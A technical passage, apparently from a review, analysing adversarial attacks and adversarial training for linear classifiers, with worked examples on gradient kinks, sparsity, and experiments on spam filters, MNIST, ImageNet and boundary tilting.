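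Since σ is continuous in the weights, the gradient jumps at exactly the weights where the attack jumps, and each jump in the gradient is σ times as large as the jump in the attack. Under L∞, when weight i rises through zero, coordinate i of the gradient jumps up by 2εσ. Under L2, the gradient is continuous except at w = 0. Averaging over a training set cannot remove the L∞ jumps, because every example's gradient jumps in the same direction.

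### One kink in numbers

Take x = (−1, 1), y = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.6, and let w = (−1, w₂) with w₂ near zero. At w₂ = 0, the score margin is 1 and both dual norms equal 1, so either attack lowers the margin to 0.4, which gives σ = 0.401. The L∞ attack moves the second coordinate of x up by 0.6 when w₂ is negative and down by 0.6 when it is positive. The table shows the loss and its slope in w₂, the second coordinate of the gradient.

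| w₂ | x + δ under L∞ | L∞ loss | L∞ slope | L2 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | (−0.4, 1.6) | 0.5195 | −0.648 | −0.406 |
| just below 0 | (−0.4, 1.6) | 0.5130 | −0.642 | −0.401 |
| just above 0 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.5130 | −0.161 | −0.401 |
| 0.01 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.5114 | −0.160 | −0.397 |

The L∞ loss is continuous at w₂ = 0, but its slope jumps there from −0.642 to −0.161. The jump of 0.482 matches 2εσ. Under L2, the slope changes by only about 0.01 over the whole range. At w₂ = 0 it is −0.401, halfway between the two L∞ slopes, because the L2 attack does not change the second coordinate there.

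### The dispute over smoothness

In optimisation theory, a function is smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz continuous. Smoothness determines how large a step gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights against the gradient, can take without overshooting. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied whether adversarial training preserves it. They assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most A‖w − w′‖ when the weights change, and by at most B‖x − x′‖ when the input changes. They then prove that the gradient of the adversarial loss changes by at most

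A‖w − w′‖ + 2εB.

The proof first changes the weights, then the attacked input. Both attacked inputs lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. The term from the second change doesn't shrink as w′ approaches w, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring weights.

Kanai and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how the attack depends on the weights. If the attack is Lipschitz continuous with constant C, the two attacked inputs are at most C‖w − w′‖ apart, and the bound becomes

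(A + BC)‖w − w′‖,

which has no constant term. Their Lemma 1 states this result for any model. They combine it with their continuity lemmas for linear classifiers to obtain two theorems. Under L2, the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant A + εB/w_min wherever ‖w‖₂ ≥ w_min > 0. Under L∞, it is Lipschitz continuous with constant A as long as no weight changes sign, because the attack then stays still.

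Kanai and colleagues are right that the earlier bound does not prove non-smoothness, because it is an upper limit that a smooth loss also satisfies. But Liu and colleagues do not entirely ignore the attack's dependence on the weights. They state it, and they locate the non-smooth points where the best attack changes abruptly. Kanai and colleagues' own argument for L∞ has a similar gap. When signs differ, they infer that the gradient is not Lipschitz continuous from the fact that the attacks are *at most* 2ε apart. The exact jump of 2εσ closes this gap, since σ is never zero.

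Liu and colleagues illustrate their claim with single-weight logistic regression, where x = 1, y = −1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(wx)). At w = 0, the adversarial loss has slope (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right. For ε = 0.6, the slope jumps by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary gradient changes with x at a rate of 1/2 there, so B = 1/2 and the term 2εB equals the jump. The example does not contradict Kanai and colleagues, whose theorems exclude w = 0.

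The smoothness under L2 gets worse near the origin. Away from it, the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss is

σ(1 − σ)(x + δ)(x + δ)ᵀ + (σε/‖w‖₂)(I − wwᵀ/‖w‖₂²).

The second term arises because the direction of the attack changes with w, and it grows without limit as ‖w‖₂ approaches zero. With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖₂ = 0.01, it contributes a curvature of 25. The usual guarantee for gradient descent then requires a step size below 2/25, or 0.08.

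Kanai and colleagues point out that descent can avoid this region if it starts from a loss below the loss at w = 0. For a classifier without a bias, we can also bound how far the weights stay from zero. The loss at zero is log 2, and its slope is at most R + ε, where R is the length of the longest training input. Any weight vector with a loss of at most ℓ₀ < log 2 therefore has length at least (log 2 − ℓ₀)/(R + ε). Under L∞, starting from a lower loss doesn't keep descent away from the kinks, because they occur wherever some weight is zero, which can happen at any distance from the origin.

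For nonlinear models, Kanai and colleagues prove that a local worst-case attack moves smoothly with the weights if it lies strictly inside the ball and the loss curves downward in every direction there. They prove a similar result for attacks on the surface of an L2 ball, but the method fails for L∞ because that norm is not twice differentiable. For a linear classifier with non-zero weights, the best attack is always on the surface. Their constant for the gradient is A + B²/c, where c measures how sharply the loss curves at the attack. They suggest that flattening the loss around the inputs, a common defence, may make training harder by lowering c. But the constant is only an upper bound, and flattening could lower B as well.

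Liu and colleagues also study stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random part of the data. After many steps, the probability that the gradient is longer than γεB is below

4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ ≥ 2.

The bound is 1/3 at γ = 4 and about 0.05 at γ = 10. With ε = 0, the same argument shows that the gradient tends to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. An upper bound on long gradients cannot establish this, but their one-weight example can, because at ε = 1.2 the slopes on either side of w = 0 are −0.1 and 1.1. The minimum is therefore at the kink, and the gradient stays away from zero however close the weight gets to the minimum.

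### Weights held at exactly zero

The same thing happens to individual weights in larger models. At a minimum of a convex function, zero is one of the subgradients. Write xⱼᵢ for coordinate i of training example j, and let σⱼ be that example's σ. Under L∞, the condition for coordinate i is

Σⱼ σⱼ(−yⱼxⱼᵢ + εuᵢ) = 0,

where uᵢ is the sign of wᵢ if wᵢ is non-zero and can be any number from −1 to 1 if wᵢ = 0. Define

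aᵢ = Σⱼ σⱼyⱼxⱼᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

a weighted average of yxᵢ in which the examples that the attack harms most count most. The condition then becomes:

- If wᵢ > 0, then aᵢ = ε.
- If wᵢ < 0, then aᵢ = −ε.
- If wᵢ = 0, then |aᵢ| ≤ ε.

So whenever |aᵢ| is strictly less than ε at a minimum, weight i is exactly zero.

If the classifier has a bias b, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives Σⱼ σⱼyⱼ = 0, so the two classes have equal total weight. Then aᵢ is half the difference between the weighted means of coordinate i in the two classes. Training therefore discards a feature when these means are less than 2ε apart, which is also when an attacker can make them coincide by moving each by less than ε.

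Suppose a classifier has no bias, the L∞ budget is 0.5, and there are four training examples, three with yx = (2, 0.8) and a fourth with yx = (−1, 0). The minimum is at w = (0.732, 0). After the attack, each of the first three examples has a margin of 1.099, so its σ is 0.25, and the fourth has a margin of −1.099, so its σ is 0.75. This gives a₁ = 0.5, which equals ε as it should for a positive weight, and a₂ = 0.4, which is below ε.

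At w = 0 all four examples count equally and the average of yx₂ is 0.6, so the second feature appears worth using early in training. Once the first weight has grown, the example it misclassifies counts as much as the other three combined, and the average drops below the budget.

At the minimum, the slope of the loss in w₂ is −0.3375 just below zero and 0.0375 just above it, so moving w₂ in either direction raises the loss. An L2 attack with the same budget would leave the same margins at these weights, because only one weight is non-zero. But the slope in w₂ would then be −0.15 on both sides, so training would give the second feature a positive weight. Under L2, unless all the weights are zero, a weight is zero at the minimum only if the weighted average is also zero.

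L∞ adversarial training therefore tends to settle at weights where its attack is discontinuous. This affects even a program that computes the sign attack exactly. At the minimum in the example, a program that uses the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the second coordinate unattacked, computes a slope of −0.15 and moves w₂ above zero, which raises the loss however small the step size is. The slope is then only 0.0375, so w₂ takes about four steps to return to zero.

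Ribeiro and colleagues compare L∞ adversarial training with the lasso, a regression method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss and also sets some weights to exactly zero. They compare L2 adversarial training with ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂². In the adversarial logistic loss, however, the norm is inside the logarithm. The pull towards zero on each weight is ε times the average σ, so it weakens as the classifier fits the examples better, whereas the lasso's pull stays constant.

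If the budget is large enough, training sets all the weights to zero. At w = 0 without a bias, every σ is 1/2, and zero is a subgradient exactly when

‖(1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm is the one that limits the attack. In the four-example data, the average of yx is (1.25, 0.6), so training fails completely from ε = 1.25 under L∞ and from about 1.39 under L2. With a bias, the threshold is half the distance between the two class means, even if one class has more examples. Liu and colleagues prove that such a threshold also exists for linear models with three or more classes. Above it, the best model gives the same answer for every input.

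### Squared error

Adversarial training for linear regression has more kinks. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, study the squared error of a linear model when an attacker can change each training input by up to ε. Let rⱼ = w·xⱼ − yⱼ be the error on example j, where yⱼ is now any number. Xiao and colleagues give the total worst-case loss as

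(‖r‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖∗)².

With a separate budget for each example, this is an upper bound rather than the exact value. The worst attack pushes each prediction ε‖w‖∗ further from its target, so the exact loss is

Σⱼ (|rⱼ| + ε‖w‖∗)².

The printed formula exceeds the exact loss by 2ε‖w‖∗(√n‖r‖₂ − ‖r‖₁), which is zero only if all the errors have the same absolute value or ε‖w‖∗ = 0. For errors of 3 and 0 with ε‖w‖∗ = 1, the exact loss is 16 + 1 = 17, but the formula gives about 19.5. The proof chains three inequalities and relies on one attack to make all of them equalities. However, equality in one requires the shifts to be proportional to the errors, while equality in another requires all the shifts to be equally large. The formula would be exact if the attacker had one budget to divide among the examples, with Σⱼ‖δⱼ‖² ≤ nε².

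Xiao and colleagues conclude from their formula that the loss under L2 perturbations has a kink only at w = 0, but the exact loss also has a kink wherever the model fits some example perfectly and w is not zero. The worst attack reverses direction there, so two opposite attacks raise the loss equally, even though the L2 ball is strictly convex. Logistic regression has no such kinks, because its loss always falls as the margin rises.

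Xiao and colleagues list further kinks under L∞ wherever a weight is zero, and under L1 wherever two weights have the same absolute value. With three or more weights, only ties for the largest absolute value cause a kink under L1. They also consider training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Averaging the three losses keeps the kinks of all three. If training uses whichever attack is worst, some of those kinks can disappear, but new ones appear at weights where the worst attack switches from one norm to another.

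### Moving the kinks into a constraint

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks by adding a variable t. For a classifier without a bias, they minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−yⱼw·xⱼ + ρt)) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗,

where ρ > 0 is a constant that sets the scale of t. Raising t only raises the loss, so the best choice is ρt = ε‖w‖∗, which recovers the adversarial loss. The function to minimise is now smooth everywhere, and the norm appears only in the constraint. The points that satisfy the constraint form a convex cone.

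Their algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of the cone. Under L2, this projection has an explicit formula. Under L∞, it shrinks every absolute weight by the same amount ελ, sets to zero any weight that would change sign, and raises t by ρλ. The constraint determines λ:

ε Σᵢ max(|wᵢ| − ελ, 0) = ρ(t + ρλ).

Ribeiro and colleagues' printed equation omits the leading factors ε and ρ. For example, with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a gradient step might lead to w = (1, 0.05) and t = 0.3, which violates the constraint. Solving the equation gives λ = 0.16, so each absolute weight shrinks by 0.08, and the projection gives w = (0.92, 0) and t = 0.46. The algorithm can therefore make weights exactly zero and keep them there, whereas the program with the sign attack kept moving away from the minimum.

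Sorting the weights gives λ in time proportional to d log d, which is usually small compared with the time to compute the gradient, proportional to nd. After k steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most order 1/k, or 1/k² with an accelerated version of the method. For training that recomputes the sign attack at each step, the guarantee is only of order 1/√k. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a loss within 0.001 of the minimum takes about 1,000 steps with the basic method, 32 with the accelerated one and a million with sign attacks.

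*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses an extra variable in a similar way to train the last, linear layer of a model against perturbations of that layer's inputs. The reformulation is exact for two classes with the logistic loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). For more than two classes, it gives only an upper bound on the usual cross-entropy loss, because that loss depends on several differences between class scores and a single perturbation generally cannot make all of them as bad as possible at once.

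### Gradient descent with large steps

A training set is robustly separable if some weights classify every example correctly under every attack within the budget. Scaling up such weights then drives the adversarial logistic loss towards zero, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow forever. The question is which direction they take. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, answer it for L∞ attacks and gradient descent with any constant step size. The direction of w converges to the robust max-margin direction, which is the w of length 1 that maximises the smallest value of

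yⱼw·xⱼ − ε‖w‖₁

over the training examples. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues (2020) required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d.

Convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t. Feng and Paudice show with an example that this rate cannot be improved. The example has two inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with y = 1, and a budget of 1/4. Ordinary training would converge to the direction (0.894, 0.447). The robust max-margin direction is (1, 0), because an attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first input to zero.

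A rough calculation explains the rate. When both weights are positive, the attacked inputs are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so increasing w₂ lowers the loss only on the second example. As w₂ grows, that example's σ shrinks relative to the other's, and each step increases w₂ by only about e^(−w₂/4) times the increase in w₁. Adding up the steps gives w₁ ≈ 4 ln t and w₂ ≈ 4 ln ln t. By this estimate, w₂ is about 19% of w₁ after a million steps and 12% after a trillion.

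For any fixed robustly separable training set, the loss falls at a rate of 1/t up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that depends on the data. Feng and Paudice prove that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a training set on which gradient descent is still above the lowest possible loss by an amount that depends only on the budget. They also show that the loss can increase at infinitely many steps. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and large step sizes can improve the rate to 1/t².

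### Exact dynamics under L2

Sabelli analyses L2 adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent that draws a new example at every step. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each class. As the dimension grows, random fluctuations average out, and the adversarial loss follows a curve determined by a system of differential equations. The theory requires non-zero starting weights because the L2 norm has no gradient at zero.

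The results are most explicit for squared error with a single Gaussian class centred at zero. If the errors r are normal with mean zero and mean square Q, then |r| averages √(2Q/π), and the exact loss for one example averages to

Q + 2ε‖w‖₂√(2Q/π) + ε²‖w‖₂².

Write ∇Q for the gradient of Q with respect to w. Differentiating the average loss gives

(1 + ε√(2/π) ‖w‖₂/√Q) ∇Q + (2ε² + 2ε√(2/π) √Q/‖w‖₂) w.

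The first term is the ordinary gradient with a larger step size, and the second is the gradient of a ridge penalty. The increase in step size and the strength of the penalty depend on the weights only through the ratio ‖w‖₂/√Q. Sabelli identifies this ratio, up to a constant factor, as the quantity that governs training, and shows that if it converges, the final weights solve an ordinary ridge regression problem.

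Sabelli also proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimum, whereas a small enough one does in ordinary least squares without noise. The exact loss suggests that this is because the attacker causes an error of at least ε‖w‖₂ on every example even at the minimum, so individual gradients stay large and keep moving the weights. In the ordinary problem, every error is zero at the minimum, so every example's gradient vanishes.

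## Experiments with linear classifiers

Because the attack formulas are exact, the error rate of a linear classifier under attack depends only on the weights, the data and the maximum perturbation size. The experiments below date from 2005 to 2020, with later results included where they change the conclusions.

### Spam filters

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), estimated how many words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a linear filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each filter has weights for just under 290,000 features, which are words and header details. It adds up the weights of the features present in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The naive Bayes filter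 sets each weight by comparing how often the feature occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

Adding a word changes one coordinate from 0 to 1, so the number of added words is the L1 norm of the perturbation. The best attack is the L1 attack with limits on the inputs, which adds the word with the most negative weight, then the next, and so on. An L∞ budget would not limit the number of added words, because adding one word and adding the whole dictionary both have L∞ norm 1.

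Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.133 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.635 in the maximum entropy filter, so to do this an attacker needs at least eight words against the first and two against the second. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, but an attacker who knows its extreme weights could find it easier to evade.

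Spammers don't usually know the weights, so Lowd and Meek tested several ways of guessing which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Common English words worked better, and words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked best. The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get the median blocked message through.

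| Source of English text | Common words, naive Bayes | Common words, maximum entropy | Words rare in spam, naive Bayes | Words rare in spam, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET posts | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

These numbers are extrapolations from the typical weight of the words on each list. Some are larger than the number of words on the list, which was at most 1,000.

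An attacker who can send test messages does much better. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just above the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to this message in turn, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. A refined version also finds which of these words have the largest weights. Adding 30 words found this way got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining helps the filter recover.

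Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* allows the penalty for a change to differ between features. If changing feature i by one unit adds a penalty of aᵢ, the total penalty is Σaᵢ|δᵢ|, a weighted L1 norm. The dual norm of the weight vector w is the largest value of |wᵢ|/aᵢ, so the attack with the smallest total penalty changes the feature with the largest ratio.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

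Goodfellow and colleagues tested the L∞ attack on logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.25. The attack added the same pattern to every 3 and subtracted it from every 7.

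The result means 99% of the test images were either already misclassified or within an L∞ distance of 0.25 from the boundary. It doesn't show how much smaller the budget could have been for the same effect. A linear softmax classifier, which computes one score per class, had an error rate of 99.9% on all ten digits with the same budget. With more than two classes, the one-step attack may not be the worst possible, so an exact attack would cause at least as many errors.

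A budget of 0.25 is large compared with the changes that motivated the experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues first argue that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one brightness level, since digital images often store only 256 levels per pixel, but their budget is about 64 levels. They defend this size because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the attacked digits. The experiment therefore shows that a linear classifier can be fooled by digits that remain readable, but it doesn't show that imperceptible changes are enough to fool it.

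Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, tried a similar attack on colour photographs. He shrank 1.2 million images to 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 inputs each) and trained a linear softmax classifier with 1,000 classes. To make the classifier label an image as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. For a given L2 norm, this direction raises the goldfish score fastest. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary between the current class and goldfish instead follows the difference between the two classes' weights.

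Karpathy reports no perturbation budget or success rate, so the experiment illustrates the attack without measuring how well it works. The best classifier was right on only 3.0% of images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The most useful result is that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, came with more resistance to the attack but lower accuracy. A strongly regularised classifier had smooth weights and an accuracy of 1.6%. With very little regularisation, accuracy was 2.8%, and almost invisible changes produced 100% confidence in the wrong class.

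Karpathy's explanation is that smaller weights force the attacker to change the image more to move the score by a given amount. This accounts for the lower confidence but not for a greater distance to the boundary, because scaling all the weights and biases together leaves that distance unchanged. Regularisation can increase the distances only by changing the weights' relative sizes or signs, or by changing the biases relative to the weights.

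### Does high dimension make linear classifiers fragile?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their results to the number of inputs, since many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. They compared this to "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights and ignores much stronger ones. They concluded that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples".

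Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with d. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifier wrong on 99% of the images, the perturbation had to have an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, so the attack was about as visible on the large images even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

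A simple calculation predicts this result. If every pixel is replaced with k copies, each with the original weight, and the bias is multiplied by k, then m and ‖w‖₁ grow by a factor of k, while ‖w‖₂ grows by √k. The L∞ distance m/‖w‖₁ therefore stays the same, and the L2 distance m/‖w‖₂ grows by √k. Here √k is 7.14, so the predicted L2 budget is 32.9, close to the measured 31.

The number of inputs does affect random noise, because the noise typically changes the score by an amount proportional to ‖w‖₂. After the enlargement, the noise must be √k times as strong in each pixel to reach the boundary, while the L∞ attack needs no larger budget. High dimension therefore widens the gap between random and worst-case perturbations without making the worst case worse.

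The enlarged images contain no new information, so this test can't show what happens when extra pixels add real detail. In Tanay and Griffin's second example, no small change fools a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, which is a direct counterexample to the stronger claim. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned weights close to zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, which is an L∞ distance of 0.5 and an L2 distance of about 35. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes.

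### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin attribute the fragility to the direction of the weights. They compare w with the line joining the average images of the two classes. A nearest-centroid classifier, which chooses the class whose average is closer, has weights along that line. The angle between its weights and w is the deviation angle. If the averages are 2a apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, the L2 distance from each average to the boundary is

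a cos(deviation angle).

The distance is largest at 0 degrees and approaches zero at 90 degrees.

A large tilt of the boundary need not affect accuracy. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.001 in both classes. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 6.3) turns the boundary by 81 degrees. The second coordinate now typically shifts scores near 1 or −1 by about 0.006, so hardly any predictions change. But the L2 distance from each average to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.157, and the L∞ distance falls from 1 to 0.137, because an attacker can now use changes in the second coordinate to help cross the boundary, even though real data barely vary in that direction.

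Regularisation controls how far a support vector machine tilts. It minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C Σⱼ max(0, 1 − mⱼ),

where a small C means strong regularisation. If C is so small that every margin stays below 1, the solution is w = C Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. When the classes have equal size, this vector points from one class average to the other, so the deviation angle is zero. A large C lets the classifier fit individual examples, including unusual ones, by using directions in which the data vary little.

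Tanay and Griffin measured the deviation angle in several experiments. In one, they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with random noise. In another, they trained on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The last column of the table gives cos(deviation angle), which is the share of the largest possible L2 distance that remains when the boundary passes through the midpoint.

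| Data and training | Deviation angle | Share of the distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Half-images with 5% noise, regularised | 2.9° | 0.999 |
| Half-images with 5% noise, not regularised | 87.3° | 0.047 |
| MNIST, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | 0.997 |
| MNIST, weakest regularisation | 82.8° | 0.125 |
| MNIST, pixels normalised first | 85.5° | 0.078 |

Without regularisation, the classifier fitted all the noise images perfectly, and the attack on it became a faint, fine-grained pattern like the ones that fool deep networks. On MNIST, test error was lowest at C = 0.01. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions of low variance. In this range, reducing the tilt also improved accuracy.

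The last row is a problem for regularisation as a general defence. Normalising each pixel before training lowered the test error to 1.2%, but the regularised classifier's weight vector was still almost at right angles to the line between the class averages. Normalisation magnifies pixels that barely vary, so the penalty no longer discourages large weights on them in the original image. PCA whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels so that they all vary equally, produced a 90-degree tilt and an error rate of 1.5%. The attack then had a length of about 10⁻¹⁸, because whitening had magnified rounding errors.

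Adversarial training avoids this problem if the budget applies to the original pixels, because the dual norm then measures the weights in those coordinates. Ribeiro and colleagues' faster algorithms reduce the need to use ordinary regularisation instead.

The deviation angle is also a useful measure only for L2 perturbations. Suppose the class averages are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the boundary passes through the origin. The nearest-centroid weights (3, 1) put each average at an L2 distance of 3.16 and an L∞ distance of 2.5 from the boundary. The weights (1, 0) tilt the boundary by 18 degrees, which lowers the L2 distance to 3 but raises the L∞ distance to 3. The weights that maximize the L∞ distance for the class averages use only the coordinate where the averages differ most.

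### Attacks along the signal and across it

*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, by Shi and Ding, tests linear support vector machines on two classes of synthetic data. The classes are Gaussian clouds centred at +μ and −μ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. Only the direction of μ, the signal, separates them, so the useful direction is known.

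Let θ be the angle between w and the signal. If the boundary passes through the origin, the L2 distance from a random example to it, counted as negative for a misclassified example, is normal with mean ‖μ‖₂ cos θ and standard deviation σ. The error rate after an L2 attack with budget ε is therefore

Φ((ε − ‖μ‖₂ cos θ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error rate. Shi and Ding derive this formula correctly, but a simplified version later in the paper multiplies ε by cos θ too and so understates the damage.

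They argue that the usual definition of an adversarial example is too broad, because a perturbation along the signal can genuinely turn an example of one class into an example of the other. They therefore add a second limit: the perturbation may move at most δ along the signal. When this limit binds, the best attack moves δ along the signal and spends the rest of its budget at right angles to it, in the direction towards which w leans. The distance to the boundary falls by

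δ cos θ + √(ε² − δ²) sin θ.

The second term is zero when the classifier points exactly along the signal and grows as the classifier tilts away from it. The table shows the resulting error rates for σ = 1, ‖μ‖₂ = 4, ε = 5.7 and δ = 1.2, the values Shi and Ding use to illustrate the two kinds of attack.

| Angle θ | No attack | Any L2 attack | At most 1.2 along the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.003% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
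| 10° | 0.004% | 96.1% | 3.7% |
| 20° | 0.009% | 97.4% | 23% |
| 30° | 0.027% | 98.7% | 64% |

The unrestricted attack defeats even the best possible classifier. Under the second limit, the attack barely affects the best classifier but causes many more errors in one tilted 20 or 30 degrees away from it, even though a tilt of that size barely changes the ordinary error rate.

Shi and Ding used 361 inputs, 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The measured error rates agreed closely with the formulas. The support vector machine made few ordinary errors once ‖μ‖₂ exceeded 2, but it needed a much stronger signal to withstand either kind of attack.

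Keeping only the ten largest weights and setting the others to zero brought the error rate under restricted attacks close to the best possible. This worked because the signal was confined to one coordinate. When Shi and Ding spread the same signal evenly over all 361 coordinates, the method failed, even though the new data were a rotated version of the old. The defence requires some knowledge of where the signal lies, and nobody has a simple definition of the signal for real images. Shi and Ding illustrate this with an MNIST image of a 1. A hand-drawn change with an L2 length of about 2.3 makes a person see a different digit, while an attack of similar length fools a neural network without changing what a person sees.

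These results help settle the dispute about dimension. The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the L2 error formula. It enters only because Shi and Ding let ε grow with √d, reasoning that a perturbation is hard to notice if it is shorter than the noise, whose typical length is σ√d. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that small changes can add up, which explains why a worst-case perturbation can be so much smaller than random noise and still cause an error. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that linearity and high dimension are enough to make a classifier fragile.

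Tanay and Griffin's account fits the evidence on linear classifiers better, at least under L2, because it predicts which classifiers will be fragile at a given accuracy. But some tilting away from the nearest-centroid direction made the MNIST classifier more accurate, and the unrestricted attack in the table succeeds without any tilt. Tanay and Griffin also suggest that a nonlinear version of tilting explains attacks on deep networks, but these experiments don't test that.

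### Adaptive and standard gradient descent

Two training methods can fit the same examples perfectly and still produce classifiers whose decision boundaries lie at very different distances from those examples. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) compares standard gradient descent with adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step using its past gradients.

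Khoury uses an artificial problem from Wilson and colleagues (2017), in which training minimises squared error. The first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and is all a classifier needs. The second and third features are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example has, and each negative example has five such features. These unique features are useless for classifying new examples. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative training examples, with n₊ > n₋.

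Adaptive methods that start from zero give every feature in the training data a weight of the same absolute value. Up to scale, the first three weights are 1, and each unique feature has the label of its example as its weight. A new example has unique features that the classifier has never seen, which have zero weight, so its score is y + 2. The classifier therefore labels every new example positive. On new positive examples, the margin is 3, and since 3 + n₊ + 5n₋ weights have absolute value 1, the distances are

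- L2: 3/√(3 + n₊ + 5n₋).
- L∞: 3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋).

Khoury's printed L2 formula is inconsistent with the weights in the paper and gives slightly larger values. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, it gives 0.201 instead of 0.185.

Standard gradient descent finds the weights of smallest L2 norm that fit the training labels exactly. They classify all new examples correctly. On positive ones, the margin and norms are proportional to

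- m: 8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ − n₋.
- ‖w‖₁: 32n₊n₋ + 20n₊ + 4n₋.
- ‖w‖₂: √((8n₊n₋ + 5n₊ + n₋)(8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ + 3n₋ + 5)).

Expanding the last expression gives minor terms that differ from those in Khoury's formula, but the differences have a negligible effect on the distances here. The table gives the distances for a new positive example when n₊ = 60 and n₋ = 40. It adds L1, which Khoury does not consider, and a classifier that uses only the first feature.

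| Weights | L2 distance | L∞ distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | 0.185 | 0.011 | 3 |
| Standard gradient descent | 1.009 | 0.257 | 1.027 |
| First feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Standard gradient descent finds a more robust classifier than the adaptive methods do under both L2 and L∞. This holds for any training set of this kind with n₊ > n₋ ≥ 1. As the training set grows, the distance to the decision boundary shrinks to zero under both norms for the adaptive methods, while for standard gradient descent it approaches 1 under L2 and 1/4 under L∞. Both classifiers use all 263 features in the example, which is further evidence that the number of inputs alone does not determine robustness.

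The full ranking depends on the norm. Under L2, standard gradient descent is slightly ahead of the classifier that uses only the first feature. Under L∞, it is far behind, because its many small weights add up to a large ‖w‖₁. Under L1, the adaptive solution comes first. Khoury finds it surprising that adaptive methods, whose weights have a small L∞ norm, do badly against L∞ attacks. Duality explains this, since protection against L∞ attacks requires a small ‖w‖₁, while a small ‖w‖∞ protects against L1 attacks. The adaptive classifier's L1 result has little practical value, however, because it labels everything positive and is therefore trivially robust on positive examples.

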